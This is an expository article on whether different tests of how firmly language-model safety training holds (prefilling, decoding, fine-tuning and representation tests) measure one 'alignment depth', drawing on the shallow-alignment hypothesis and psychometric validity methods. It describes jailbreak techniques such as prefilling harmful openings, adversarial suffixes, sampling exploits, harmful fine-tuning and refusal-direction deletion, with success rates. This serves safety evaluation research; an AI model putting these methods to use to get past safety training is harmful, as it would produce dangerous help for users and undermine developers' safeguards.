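# Is alignment depth one property? Whether tests of how firmly safety training holds agree with one another

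## Safety training and the claim that it is shallow

Alignment depth is how firmly a language model's safety training holds when something disturbs the model. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or burglary, and researchers keep finding ways to make that training fail. A model is called "shallowly aligned" if its safety training fails easily and "deeply aligned" if it holds.

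The labels "shallow" and "deep" rest on four different kinds of test. A prefilling test fixes the first words of the model's answer and checks whether the model still goes on to refuse. A decoding test changes how the software picks each word. A fine-tuning test trains the model further, on harmful or harmless data, and measures how much less safe it becomes. A representation test reads or alters the model's internal state while it runs. Any one of these tests can give a model either label, and whether all four give the same models the label "deep" is an empirical question.

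### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 draws, each depending on all the text before it. Settings such as temperature affect the draw, and a high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network and change only when the model is trained. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes, and they change with every input.

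In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed the network enormous amounts of varied data to produce a base model. A base model does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences.

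That further training is called post-training, and it includes most safety training. Training by examples (supervised fine-tuning) uses prompts paired with written answers and makes each successive token of the answer more probable. For safety, the prompts are harmful requests and the answers are refusals. Training by preferences works on whole answers. People, or a model standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and the training pushes the model toward the better one and away from the worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer, while direct preference optimisation does without that network. Lambert writes that examples update the model token by token, whereas preferences tune the response as a whole and also show the model what to avoid.

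Safety training produces formulaic refusals. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

### What an attacker can touch

A jailbreak is any method of getting a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The methods available depend on the attacker's access to the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, distinguish input attacks, which change only the text given to the model, from tampering attacks, which change its weights or activations. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can change only the input, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight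 model can also change its weights and activations. Some companies offer access between these two levels by letting customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights.

Prefilling doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires an interface that lets the attacker write part of the model's answer. Changing the temperature also requires access to a setting that a plain chat window may not expose.

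Access also limits what a tester can conclude. Che and colleagues point out that there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the universe, so nobody can search all possible inputs. The worst behaviour found by testing inputs is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model would do. This is one reason to test a model by tampering with it, even when future attackers will only be able to send it text.

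### Counting failures

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful. The score depends heavily on the judge, which may be a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, or another language model instructed to grade the answer. Each is a substitute, often a poor one, for the standard that the researchers care about. Chouldechova and colleagues add that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, a view that other researchers increasingly question.

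At least one study has measured how much the choice of judge affects the ASR. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under an attack that appends an optimised string to the request. The ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier gave Llama-2 a higher ASR than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference was not significant after statistical correction. Another gave Llama-3 the higher ASR (7.7% against 3.5%), and a human annotator found almost no difference between the models. The cutoff also mattered. On a five-point scale of harm, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

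The judges still agreed on large differences. All eight found that deleting the refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose removal suppresses refusal in many models, worked better than the appended string by 58 to 91 percentage points. Models with similar results are harder to rank reliably, which is a problem for comparing a dozen similar models.

### The shallow-alignment hypothesis

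In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that many known jailbreaks work because safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of the answer. This is enough to produce a refusal, but it leaves the rest of the base model's behaviour largely unchanged. They called this shallow safety alignment. The revised version, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), keeps the argument and has become the standard reference for it.

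A little probability shows why such a thing could happen. Write x for a harmful request, h for a harmful answer and h₁ for that answer's first token. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training meant to make the harmful answer improbable can succeed by driving the first factor to zero. In the extreme case, the second factor stays at 1. The model then looks perfectly safe in ordinary use, but if anything gets it past h₁, it produces the rest of the answer as though it had had no safety training.

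This shortcut works only if a refusal opening is enough by itself to keep the rest of the answer safe. Qi and colleagues tested that on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have no safety training. They gave the models the HEx-PHI requests, wrote the opening words of a refusal into each answer, and let the model continue. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

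| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied, so supplying half a dozen words closed most of the gap between a model with safety training and one without. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a pattern the base model learned from ordinary text, where people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked. The longer openings worked better than the short ones, presumably because text can continue in more ways after a bare apology.

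The cutoff is strict, so grudging or partial compliance after an apology would not show up in the 2.1%. Qi and colleagues also slightly overstate the result in the preprint, where they write that "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as a trained one. That is about right for Gemma (2.7% against 2.1%), but for Llama-2 the figures are 5.4% against zero.

Qi and colleagues chose these two models because, among models with public weights, their safety training was closest to what the leading companies were doing at the time. Both are small and, as of the end of 2026, several generations out of date, so the percentages are evidence about how safety training worked in 2023 and early 2024.

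The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that trained models take it. The main evidence that they do is a token-by-token comparison in which trained and base models differed most at the start of a harmful answer. There is also a plausible explanation for why training would change little beyond the start of an answer. People do not write example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the examples contain no late refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on answers it wrote itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. Later papers have tried to support this explanation more rigorously. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to a training signal that is strong at early positions and weakens along the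 answer, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem with a similar conclusion for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

Qi and colleagues then use the one fault to account for four weaknesses that other researchers had found separately:

- Adversarial suffixes are strings, found by automated search, that make a model comply when they follow a harmful request. The search usually aims only at making an agreeable opening likely, and on this account the opening is all it needs.
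- Prefilling supplies the agreeable opening directly.
- Sampling exploits vary the temperature and similar settings over many attempts, until by chance an answer starts with something other than a refusal.
- Fine-tuning attacks train the model on a small set of harmful examples, and the largest changes fall on the first few tokens, where the safety training had been.

The explanation is economical, but Qi and colleagues say outright that it does not cover every vulnerability. Some of the people who cite it are less careful. Two years on, *ShallowDefend* (2026) presents the shallowness of current models as a known fact, while *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, still classes it as a hypothesis tied to the models and attacks in the original experiments. The evidence above favors the survey's position, because a result on two model families can show that a fault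 occurs but not how widespread it is.

### Two readings of "one depth"

If one fault lies behind four weaknesses, it is natural to treat depth as a single property of a model's alignment. The literature has moved some way toward doing so. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) call post-training alignment fundamentally shallow. Among other evidence, they cite findings that ten harmful training examples can undo it, that it sits in the first few tokens of an answer, that it relies on a small fraction of the network's neurons, and that a single direction in the activations can control it. The word "shallow" here covers findings about an amount of data, a position in the answer, a number of neurons and the geometry of the activations.

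Other papers define depth more narrowly. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures alignment depth as the difference between the trained model and its base model at each token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses depth to mean how far the model has got into its answer. It reports that, with the right probe, the activations separate harmful from harmless text more cleanly the further a harmful answer has run, which is hard to square with the claim that safety training is shallow. A model's safety training could therefore look shallow in its behavior even though its activations still distinguish harmful text deep into an answer.

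The phrase "alignment depth" often covers two different claims. The common-cause reading is that one fault, safety concentrated in the opening tokens of a response, contributes to several weaknesses. This is a claim about mechanism, and it can be tested by repairing the fault and seeing whether the weaknesses shrink. The single-scale reading is that models differ in how deep their alignment goes, and that every good depth test ranks them in roughly the same order. Because this claim is about differences between models, testing it requires running several tests on each of many models.

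The common-cause reading can be true even if the single-scale reading is false. Suppose that safety training affected only the first five tokens of a response, and did so to the same degree in every chat model in use. This shared weakness would help explain why suffixes, prefilling and fine-tuning all work, but not why one model does better than another against any of them. Those differences would have other causes, such as how probable the refusal opening was to begin with or how strongly the weights respond to a few steps of training. These causes need not be correlated, so the prefilling ranking and the fine-tuning ranking might be unrelated.

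Agreement between tests also doesn't prove that they measure one property. A company that spends heavily on safety may do well on every test by using a separate safeguard for each. The tests would then agree about which models are best even though no shared mechanism produced the results.

In an appendix, Qi and colleagues say that depth "may be multi-dimensional", and they never claim that it forms a single scale. They mention that the word could also mean a model's ability to stay safe through later adaptation. Their results give some support for separating the two meanings. They trained a version of Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings, and it resisted prefilling, suffix and sampling attacks much better than the original, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safety.

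The idea that alignment depth is a single scale needs its own evidence. Do prefilling, decoding, fine-tuning and representation tests rank a given set of models in the same order, and how closely must the rankings agree before depth counts as one property? When developers train a model to pass one test, do its results on the others improve? Does any test predict how well a model will resist jailbreaks that the test didn't include, or how much safety the model will lose when a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data? If the tests disagree, what does it mean to call a model deeply aligned when it has passed only one of them?

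## What it takes for several tests to measure one property

Testers can't observe alignment depth directly. They infer how firmly the training holds from a model's refusals and answers. Psychologists call a property that has to be inferred in this way a construct, and their examples include intelligence and extraversion. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, contrasts constructs with height, which can be measured directly, and applies the psychologists' methods to language models.

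Many of those methods go back to *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). Its main point is that agreement between tests is weak evidence that they measure the same property until we know how different the tests are and what else they correlate with.

### Repeating a test and replacing it

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. The difference is one of degree. Running the same prefilling test twice with fresh random draws measures reliability. Changing the harmful requests makes the comparison slightly more demanding. Comparing prefilling with decoding is more demanding than that, although both tests interfere with the tokens of the answer. Comparing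 prefilling with fine-tuning is the most demanding of the four, because prefilling changes text and fine-tuning changes weights. A correlation of 0.7 between prefilling and fine-tuning results would therefore be better evidence for a single depth than the same correlation between prefilling and decoding.

Every test score reflects both the property being measured and the procedure used to measure it. Two depth tests that use the same lenient judge may agree because of the judge. Such method effects can be very large. Campbell and Fiske reprint a study from the 1930s in which classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the same child's honesty, but only 0.13 with the child's courtesy score on a word-association test. The classmates apparently rated both traits according to their general opinion of the child.

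Convergent validity is the degree to which different tests of one construct agree. A construct also needs discriminant validity, which means that its tests agree more with one another than with tests of other things. The classic failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.31 and 0.48 with the matching subtests of ordinary mental ability. These results gave no reason to believe in a separate social intelligence. There would likewise be no reason to believe in alignment depth as a separate property if prefilling results agreed with exam scores as closely as they agreed with fine-tuning results.

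### The crossed design

Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure several properties, each by several methods, and examine all the correlations together. For alignment depth, sensible properties to measure are safety depth, general capability and over-refusal (the tendency to refuse harmless requests). Capability should be included because stronger models may simply do better at everything, and over-refusal because a model that refuses nearly every request will look deeply aligned on any test that counts refusals. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models with better refusal scores tend to have worse over-refusal scores.

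The tester then uses each disturbance to measure depth, over-refusal and capability. With prefilling, the tester can measure depth by starting the answer to a harmful request with compliant words. For over-refusal, the tester starts the answer to a harmless request with an apology and checks whether the model still helps. For capability, the tester starts the answer to an exam question with a wrong step and counts how often the model still gets the right result. Fine-tuning takes only one round of training, after which the tester gives the model harmful requests, harmless requests and an exam. Decoding and representation tests can work the same way. That makes 12 scores per model and 66 correlations between the scores, only six of which are between two tests of depth.

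The table gives the pattern that each explanation of the depth scores predicts, ignoring the signs of the correlations and assuming for simplicity that the three properties are unrelated.

| What the depth scores mostly reflect | Two depth tests, different methods | Depth and capability, different methods | Depth and over-refusal, different methods | Depth and over-refusal, same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
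| one safety depth | high | low | low | low |
| general capability | high | high | low | low |
| readiness to refuse anything | high | low | high | high |
| the test procedure | low | low | low | high |
| a separate property for each test | low | low | low | low |

Three of the five explanations predict high agreement between depth tests, so high agreement alone can't distinguish among those three. The correlations also have to be compared with one another, because the properties may well be related, and the entries in the "low" cells will then be above zero. Campbell and Fiske ask that correlations between tests of one property be clearly above zero and that they exceed the correlations with other properties, whether those are measured by different methods or by the same one. They also require the properties to relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses.

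There is no fixed cutoff for how closely the depth tests must agree, because their agreement has to be compared with how strongly they correlate with other properties, such as capability. A correlation of 0.45 between prefilling and fine-tuning results would be respectable evidence that they measure one property if each correlated 0.1 with capability, but nearly worthless if each correlated 0.5 with it.

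The extra comparisons matter in real data. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used the crossed design on language models that simulate human users, measuring six facets of personality by three methods. Of 360 checks, 99% met the requirement that same-facet correlations be above zero, but only 68% passed once the two comparisons with other facets were added, even though the average same-facet correlation was 0.73.

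Two clearly distinct methods are enough for the design to show convergence, but a study can distinguish a property only from the other properties it includes. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add that the design's original guidelines use raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error, and include no formal significance tests. They also stress that the line between property and method depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone studying alignment in general will treat effects peculiar to prefilling as a nuisance, while a company whose customers can prefill answers may want to measure those effects.

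Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when tests meant to measure the same property disagree. In the case of two depth tests, both may be inadequate measures of depth, one may measure something else, or depth may not be "a functional unity", in which case each test measures a different tendency. A low correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it alone that depth is several properties.

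### The one-factor model

The claim that depth is a single scale has a standard mathematical form:

xᵢⱼ = λⱼdᵢ + sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j, and dᵢ is the model's depth. The loading λⱼ is how strongly test j responds to depth. The term sᵢⱼ is whatever else test j consistently picks up in model i, and eᵢⱼ is noise that varies between repeats of the test. Suppose that depth and all the scores have standard deviation 1, that higher scores mean more resistance, and that dᵢ, sᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼ are unrelated to one another.

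Separating sᵢⱼ from eᵢⱼ shows why a reliable test can still be a poor measure of depth. If a prefilling test has a loading of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.9, depth accounts for 0.3² = 9% of the variation in its scores and noise (eᵢⱼ) for 10%. The remaining 81% is specific to prefilling (sᵢⱼ) and will recur when the test is repeated.

The model is useful because data can contradict it. If depth is all that the tests share, the correlation between any two of them must equal the product of their loadings. Suppose the prefilling, decoding, fine-tuning and representation tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Then prefilling and decoding correlate at 0.72, fine-tuning and representation correlate at 0.42, and the product of these two correlations is 0.30. Pairing prefilling with fine-tuning (0.63) and decoding with representation (0.48) also gives a product of 0.30, as does the third possible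 pairing. For any four tests that share only one factor, these three products must be equal, apart from sampling error.

Suppose that prefilling and decoding scores correlate at 0.8, fine-tuning and representation scores correlate at 0.8, and every correlation across the two pairs is 0.2. A single factor can't produce this pattern, even though all six correlations are positive. It would make the product of the two within-pair correlations equal to each product of cross-pair correlations, but the first is 0.64 and the others are 0.04. Explaining the scores would take at least two factors, perhaps one for disturbances of the answer and another for disturbances of the model's internals.

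Three tests are too few for this check, because some set of loadings will nearly always reproduce three positive correlations exactly, even if the model is false.

If the tests measure one property, depth should account for all the agreement between them. Among models of equal depth, a model's prefilling score should not help predict its fine-tuning score. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) call this local independence in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. If the scores are still correlated, the tests share something besides depth, such as a judge. A reliable zero or negative correlation between two tests across models of different depths would also count against the one-property hypothesis, unless one of the tests has a loading of zero, meaning it doesn't measure depth.

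A bad fit is stronger evidence against a model than a good fit is for it, because different models of what produced the data can predict exactly the same correlations, as Borsboom and colleagues point out. Here, the most obvious alternative explanation for the correlations is the size of the language models. Kearns reviews an analysis of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark scores, and size explained a quarter of the variation in that factor. In a smaller study of 29 models, the largest factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns concludes that factors of this kind are often proxies for scale. Psychologists seldom had to worry about this because people have no design parameter that influences their results on nearly every test.

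The one-factor model describes differences between language models and doesn't predict what happens when a developer changes one of them. Training a model to recover from harmful openings may raise only sᵢⱼ for the prefilling test and leave dᵢ unchanged, much as coaching for one exam can raise a student's mark without making the student cleverer. A training method that improves one test and not the others is therefore weak evidence against a single depth. If every method tested behaved that way, though, it would be hard to say what role a single depth played.

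### A cause or a total

So far we have treated depth as a cause of the test results, but it could also be something that testers construct from them. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the difference with dominance and socioeconomic status. Being dominant causes a person to agree that they would make a good military leader. A raise in salary, by contrast, changes a person's socioeconomic status, and the change in status doesn't cause the raise.

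*Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) recommends a thought experiment that asks whether a change in the property should change all the indicators, and whether a change in one indicator would in itself change the property. For alignment depth, the answers depend on whether "depth" means a mechanism inside the model or the model's overall resistance to disturbance, which people who use the word seldom specify. For example, if a developer adds a defence that works only against fine-tuning, the mechanism is unaffected and the fine-tuning test becomes misleading, but the model's overall resistance increases.

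The choice matters because only indicators with a common cause have to correlate. Bollen and Bauldry give the contrasting example of social interaction, measured by time spent with friends, family, strangers and co-workers. Someone who sees a lot of their family need not see a lot of strangers. But leaving out one of the four changes what the total means, whereas leaving out one of several good tests of dominance only reduces precision. If depth is an index like social interaction, prefilling and fine-tuning results can disagree by any amount, but doing well on prefilling doesn't justify skipping the fine-tuning test.

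Bollen and Bauldry distinguish causal indicators, which influence a real property without completely determining it, from composites, which are weighted sums whose weights can change with their purpose. A company that hosts a model and allows no fine-tuning might give a fine-tuning test no weight in its index, while a developer about to release a model's parameters should give it a lot. Principal component analysis also produces a composite, the weighted sum that captures the most variation, so one large component in a set of attack results is not by itself evidence of a common cause.

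A statistical test can help decide whether the property causes the scores or the scores cause the property. *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators* (Bollen and Ting, 2000) compares the two models using equalities like those among the four correlations above. But Bollen and Bauldry hold that no definitive test exists and that the decision depends on knowledge of the subject, which for language models means knowing something about how refusal works inside them.

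### Noise and narrow samples

Noise pulls correlations towards zero. Charles Spearman, who founded factor analysis, published a correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose a prefilling test with reliability 0.6 correlates 0.45 with a fine-tuning test with reliability 0.7. Two tests this noisy would correlate only √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65, even if they measured exactly the same thing. Dividing 0.45 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of about 0.69. A correlation can still be low after correction. In the study of schoolchildren, the word-association measure of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28, but correcting for noise in both measures raises its correlation with the classmates' ratings from 0.13 to just 0.27.

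The corrected figure estimates how strongly the properties are correlated, not how well one test predicts another. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* relays the caution that the correction leaves the tests' predictive power unchanged, so someone choosing a model based on one noisy prefilling score still has only the uncorrected 0.45 to rely on. The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Rerunning identical prompts usually gives a higher reliability than changing the prompts or the judge, and a lower reliability means a larger correction. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so applying it to rank correlations gives only an approximation.

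Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.81. Dividing both ends by 0.65 widens the interval to between −0.26 and more than 1, the highest value a correlation can take. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety scores for AI agents, one for recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents and one for not carrying out harmful tasks. The scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They judged even 18 models too few to support any claim about underlying factors.

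Two tests of the same property can correlate weakly if the models tested differ too little in that property. Suppose two tests both measure depth, each with noise that has a standard deviation of 5 points. In a group of models whose true depth has a standard deviation of 10 points, the tests correlate 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80. In a group where that standard deviation is only 3 points, the same tests correlate 9/(9 + 25) = 0.26. Statisticians call this restricted range. It is a danger for safety research because, as Kearns notes, companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing. If every model in a study refuses nearly everything, the results can't show whether two tests agree.

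Too much spread has the opposite effect and inflates the correlation. Suppose ten safety-trained models and ten base models differ by 40 points on both tests, while scores within each group vary by 5 points and are unrelated between the tests. The correlation across all twenty models is 0.94, entirely because both tests can tell a trained model from an untrained one. A safety test should at least be able to do that, but this doesn't show that it can tell whether one trained model's alignment is deeper than another's. A study therefore has to cover a wide enough range of trained models and report the correlation among them separately.

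### Four kinds of agreement

Researchers who say that two tests "agree" may mean any of four things: the tests rank models in the same order, one mechanism inside the models produces both results, one result sets a limit on the other, or one result predicts the other. Each can be true without the others. The table gives invented attack success rates for four models, always listed in the same order.

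| Only this claim holds | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| same ranking | prefilling: 10, 20, 30, 40% | fine-tuning: 1, 2, 3, 95% |
| shared cause | prefilling: 60, 70, 80, 90% | fine-tuning: 70, 95, 65, 85% |
| bound | fine-tuning: 90, 92, 94, 96% | text attack: 20, 60, 5, 40% |
| prediction | prefilling: 20, 40, 60, 80% | fine-tuning: 80, 60, 40, 20% |

If each developer were equally good at two unrelated safeguards, the two tests would still rank the models in the same order, as they do in the first row. A fifth model with 35% under prefilling could have anything from 3% to 95% under fine-tuning and still fit that order. A model's result on one test doesn't set a limit on its result on the other, since fine-tuning does less damage than prefilling to three of the models and more to the fourth.

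The shared-cause row is consistent with safety training that is equally shallow in every model. Making the training deeper would lower all eight numbers, even though the rank correlation is zero.

One test can set an upper limit on the results of another simply because its attacker has more access. Anyone who has a model's weights can also send it text, so the worst they can do is at least as bad as the worst that a person limited to text can do. In the table, fine-tuning overwrites the refusals, while the text attack exploits a language that the safety training neglected. Although the two share no mechanism, the fine-tuning figure is a safe upper limit for the text attack in all four models. That limit is nearly useless for choosing between the models, because "at most 94%" is also true of a model that gives way 5% of the time. A real fine-tuning test only approximates the worst case, so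 a tester would have to check that its limit holds for other attacks.

One test can predict another even when the two rank models in opposite orders. Suppose every developer has the same fixed safety budget, split between a team working on prefilling and a team working on fine-tuning. The more a developer spends on one, the less it has for the other, and subtracting a model's prefilling score from 100 gives its fine-tuning score exactly. The scores are related because the budgets are the same size, not because the models share a mechanism. The prediction would fail for a developer with a larger budget, so a predictive claim needs checking on models, and preferably developers, that weren't used to find the pattern.

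## Depth along the response: prefilling and sampling tests

The most literal kind of depth is position in the answer, counted in tokens. A model that stops refusing after five tokens of harmful text has shallower alignment than one that still refuses after fifty.

Researchers test depth along the response in three ways. They compare the trained model's probabilities with the base model's at each position to measure how much training changed them. They start the answer with harmful text to see whether the model recovers. They also sample many answers without supplying any of the text to measure how often the model departs from its refusal on its own. Qi and colleagues used all three tests on Llama-2 and traced the results to one fault, but a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

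*Safety Depth in Large Language Models* uses "depth" in another sense, to mean the position at which the developer decides the model should refuse. The paper also finds that larger ensembles, which combine several outputs, can make up for shallower alignment.

### Change from the base model

Take a harmful request and a harmful answer that some other model wrote. Give the trained model and its base model the request and the first t tokens of the answer, and compare their probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

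D(t) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, P is the trained model's probability for v and Q is the base model's. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the trained model gives a 99% chance to a token that opens a refusal and the base model gives it 5%, with everything else lumped together, D is about 2.9.

Qi and colleagues paired the 330 HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and averaged D(t) over the pairs. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They describe this as safety training using most of its KL "budget" on the opening. This description is a little loose, because per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole answers only when the trained model wrote the answers, and it would almost never write these.

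A bigger problem is that KL divergence measures how much a model's predictions differ from its base model's, but not whether the difference makes it safer. A model that had learned to give harmful instructions as numbered lists instead of paragraphs would diverge from its base model at many positions and be no safer. Sustained divergence is therefore weak evidence of deep alignment.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a signed measure instead. At each position, it subtracts the aligned model's log-probability for the actual harmful token from the unaligned model's. A positive score means training made that token less likely. On average over 200 harmful answers, the paper's own training method suppressed the harmful tokens more than the baseline did at nearly every position up to 128, and the resulting model also resisted prefilling better. The signed measure can still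 mislead, because training that makes "mix" less likely and "combine" more likely gets a positive score even though the instructions are the same.

### A formal definition

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* turns the pattern into a definition. Alignment is shallow if, for any tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ above zero, there are positions t₁ ≤ t₂, both above zero, such that

KL(p_data, p_aligned) < ε₁ for 0 ≤ t < t₁, and

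‖p_aligned − p_base‖ < ε₂ for t > t₂.

These are all distributions over the next token, given the request and the first t tokens of the answer, and p_data describes the answers in the safety training set. Near the start of an answer, the model behaves like the safety training data. Beyond t₂, it behaves almost like the base model again. This does no harm when the answer is a refusal, because a base model that has begun an apology usually continues refusing, but when the answer is harmful, nothing stops the model from continuing it.

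Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because the match with the training data has to hold for every tolerance and so has to be perfect at the first token. It is also too loose, because nothing limits t₂, so a model whose safety training reached the last token of every answer would still count as shallow. Fixing ε₂ at some small number makes the definition more useful. The smallest t₂ that satisfies it is then a depth in tokens, which testers can compare between models as long as they use the same answers.

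The paper's theorem derives shallowness from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of base models to continue an answer the way it began. The theorem assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives the next token of such an answer a probability above 1 − ε. The gradients at those positions are then at most a constant times √(2ε), so safety training can change the probabilities there only slightly. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities do rise sharply after the opening, but to values of around 0.5, which the paper argues are high for ordinary prose. At ε = 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. The theorem therefore offers an explanation for shallowness but doesn't predict how strong it should be.

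*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It proves that the training gradient at a position equals the covariance between two quantities. One is the harm expected from the whole answer given the text so far, and the other is the change in the weights that would make the chosen token more likely. Once the text so far determines whether the answer is harmful, the next token can't change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and training has no effect at that position. On this account, a developer who wants a model to stop halfway through a harmful answer has to train for that specifically.

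### Recovery from a harmful opening

For the prefilling test, Qi and colleagues began each answer with the first k tokens of the prepared harmful answer and let the model continue. With no prefix, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied. Its ASR was 42.1% after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, and the curve then flattened, as expected if little protection was left to remove.

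The curve also levels off well short of 100%. Because the judge counted only answers with the top harm score, the other 43% include weak or incomplete answers as well as refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* measures refusals directly, by searching the model's next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusal fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after a 25-token prefix, including in recent models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The two papers' percentages aren't comparable, because a model that rambles harmlessly would pass Qi and colleagues' test but fail the one in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

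The length of the prefix matters just as much. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did better than most models, but it still refused less than 25% of the time at 100 tokens. The effect is even clearer in models trained on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal. Qi and colleagues' version of Llama-2 had an ASR of at most 4.5% with prefixes of up to 40 tokens, but tests that stop there may miss failures at longer prefixes. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with the same kind of training at 500 tokens, where it refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four benchmarks, compared with between 0% and 1.3% for the ordinary chat model.

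*Any-Depth Alignment* concludes that such training merely moves the failure point further along. "Merely" seems harsh, because the training used harmful openings of at most about 100 tokens, and a model that still refuses half the time at 500 has learned something that extends well beyond its examples. A failure at 500 tokens also may not matter much, since whoever supplies the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer may already have most of what they want. This objection is weaker for Claude, which in some of the paper's examples continued at length from openings of 100 to 200 tokens that had little specific content.

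*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* placed a harmful passage partway through a refusal to test whether position alone determines how much damage harmful text does. If it does, the passage should do no more damage there than at the start of the response. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI for three chat models trained to recover from 50-token harmful openings.

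| Model | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 25 harmful tokens mid-refusal | 100 harmful tokens at the start | 100 harmful tokens mid-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.8% | 18.4% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 18.3% | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 24.8% |

In every case, the passage did more damage in the middle of a refusal than at the start, although for Gemma the difference at 100 tokens is small. The models seem to have learned to recover from a harmful start more than from harmful text in general. Llama-3.1's prefilling score of 1.3%, though accurate for that test, is a poor guide to its result on a test that differs only in where the harmful text goes. The paper infers that "depth" is not the basic property, and that training should teach models to break off a harmful passage wherever it occurs.

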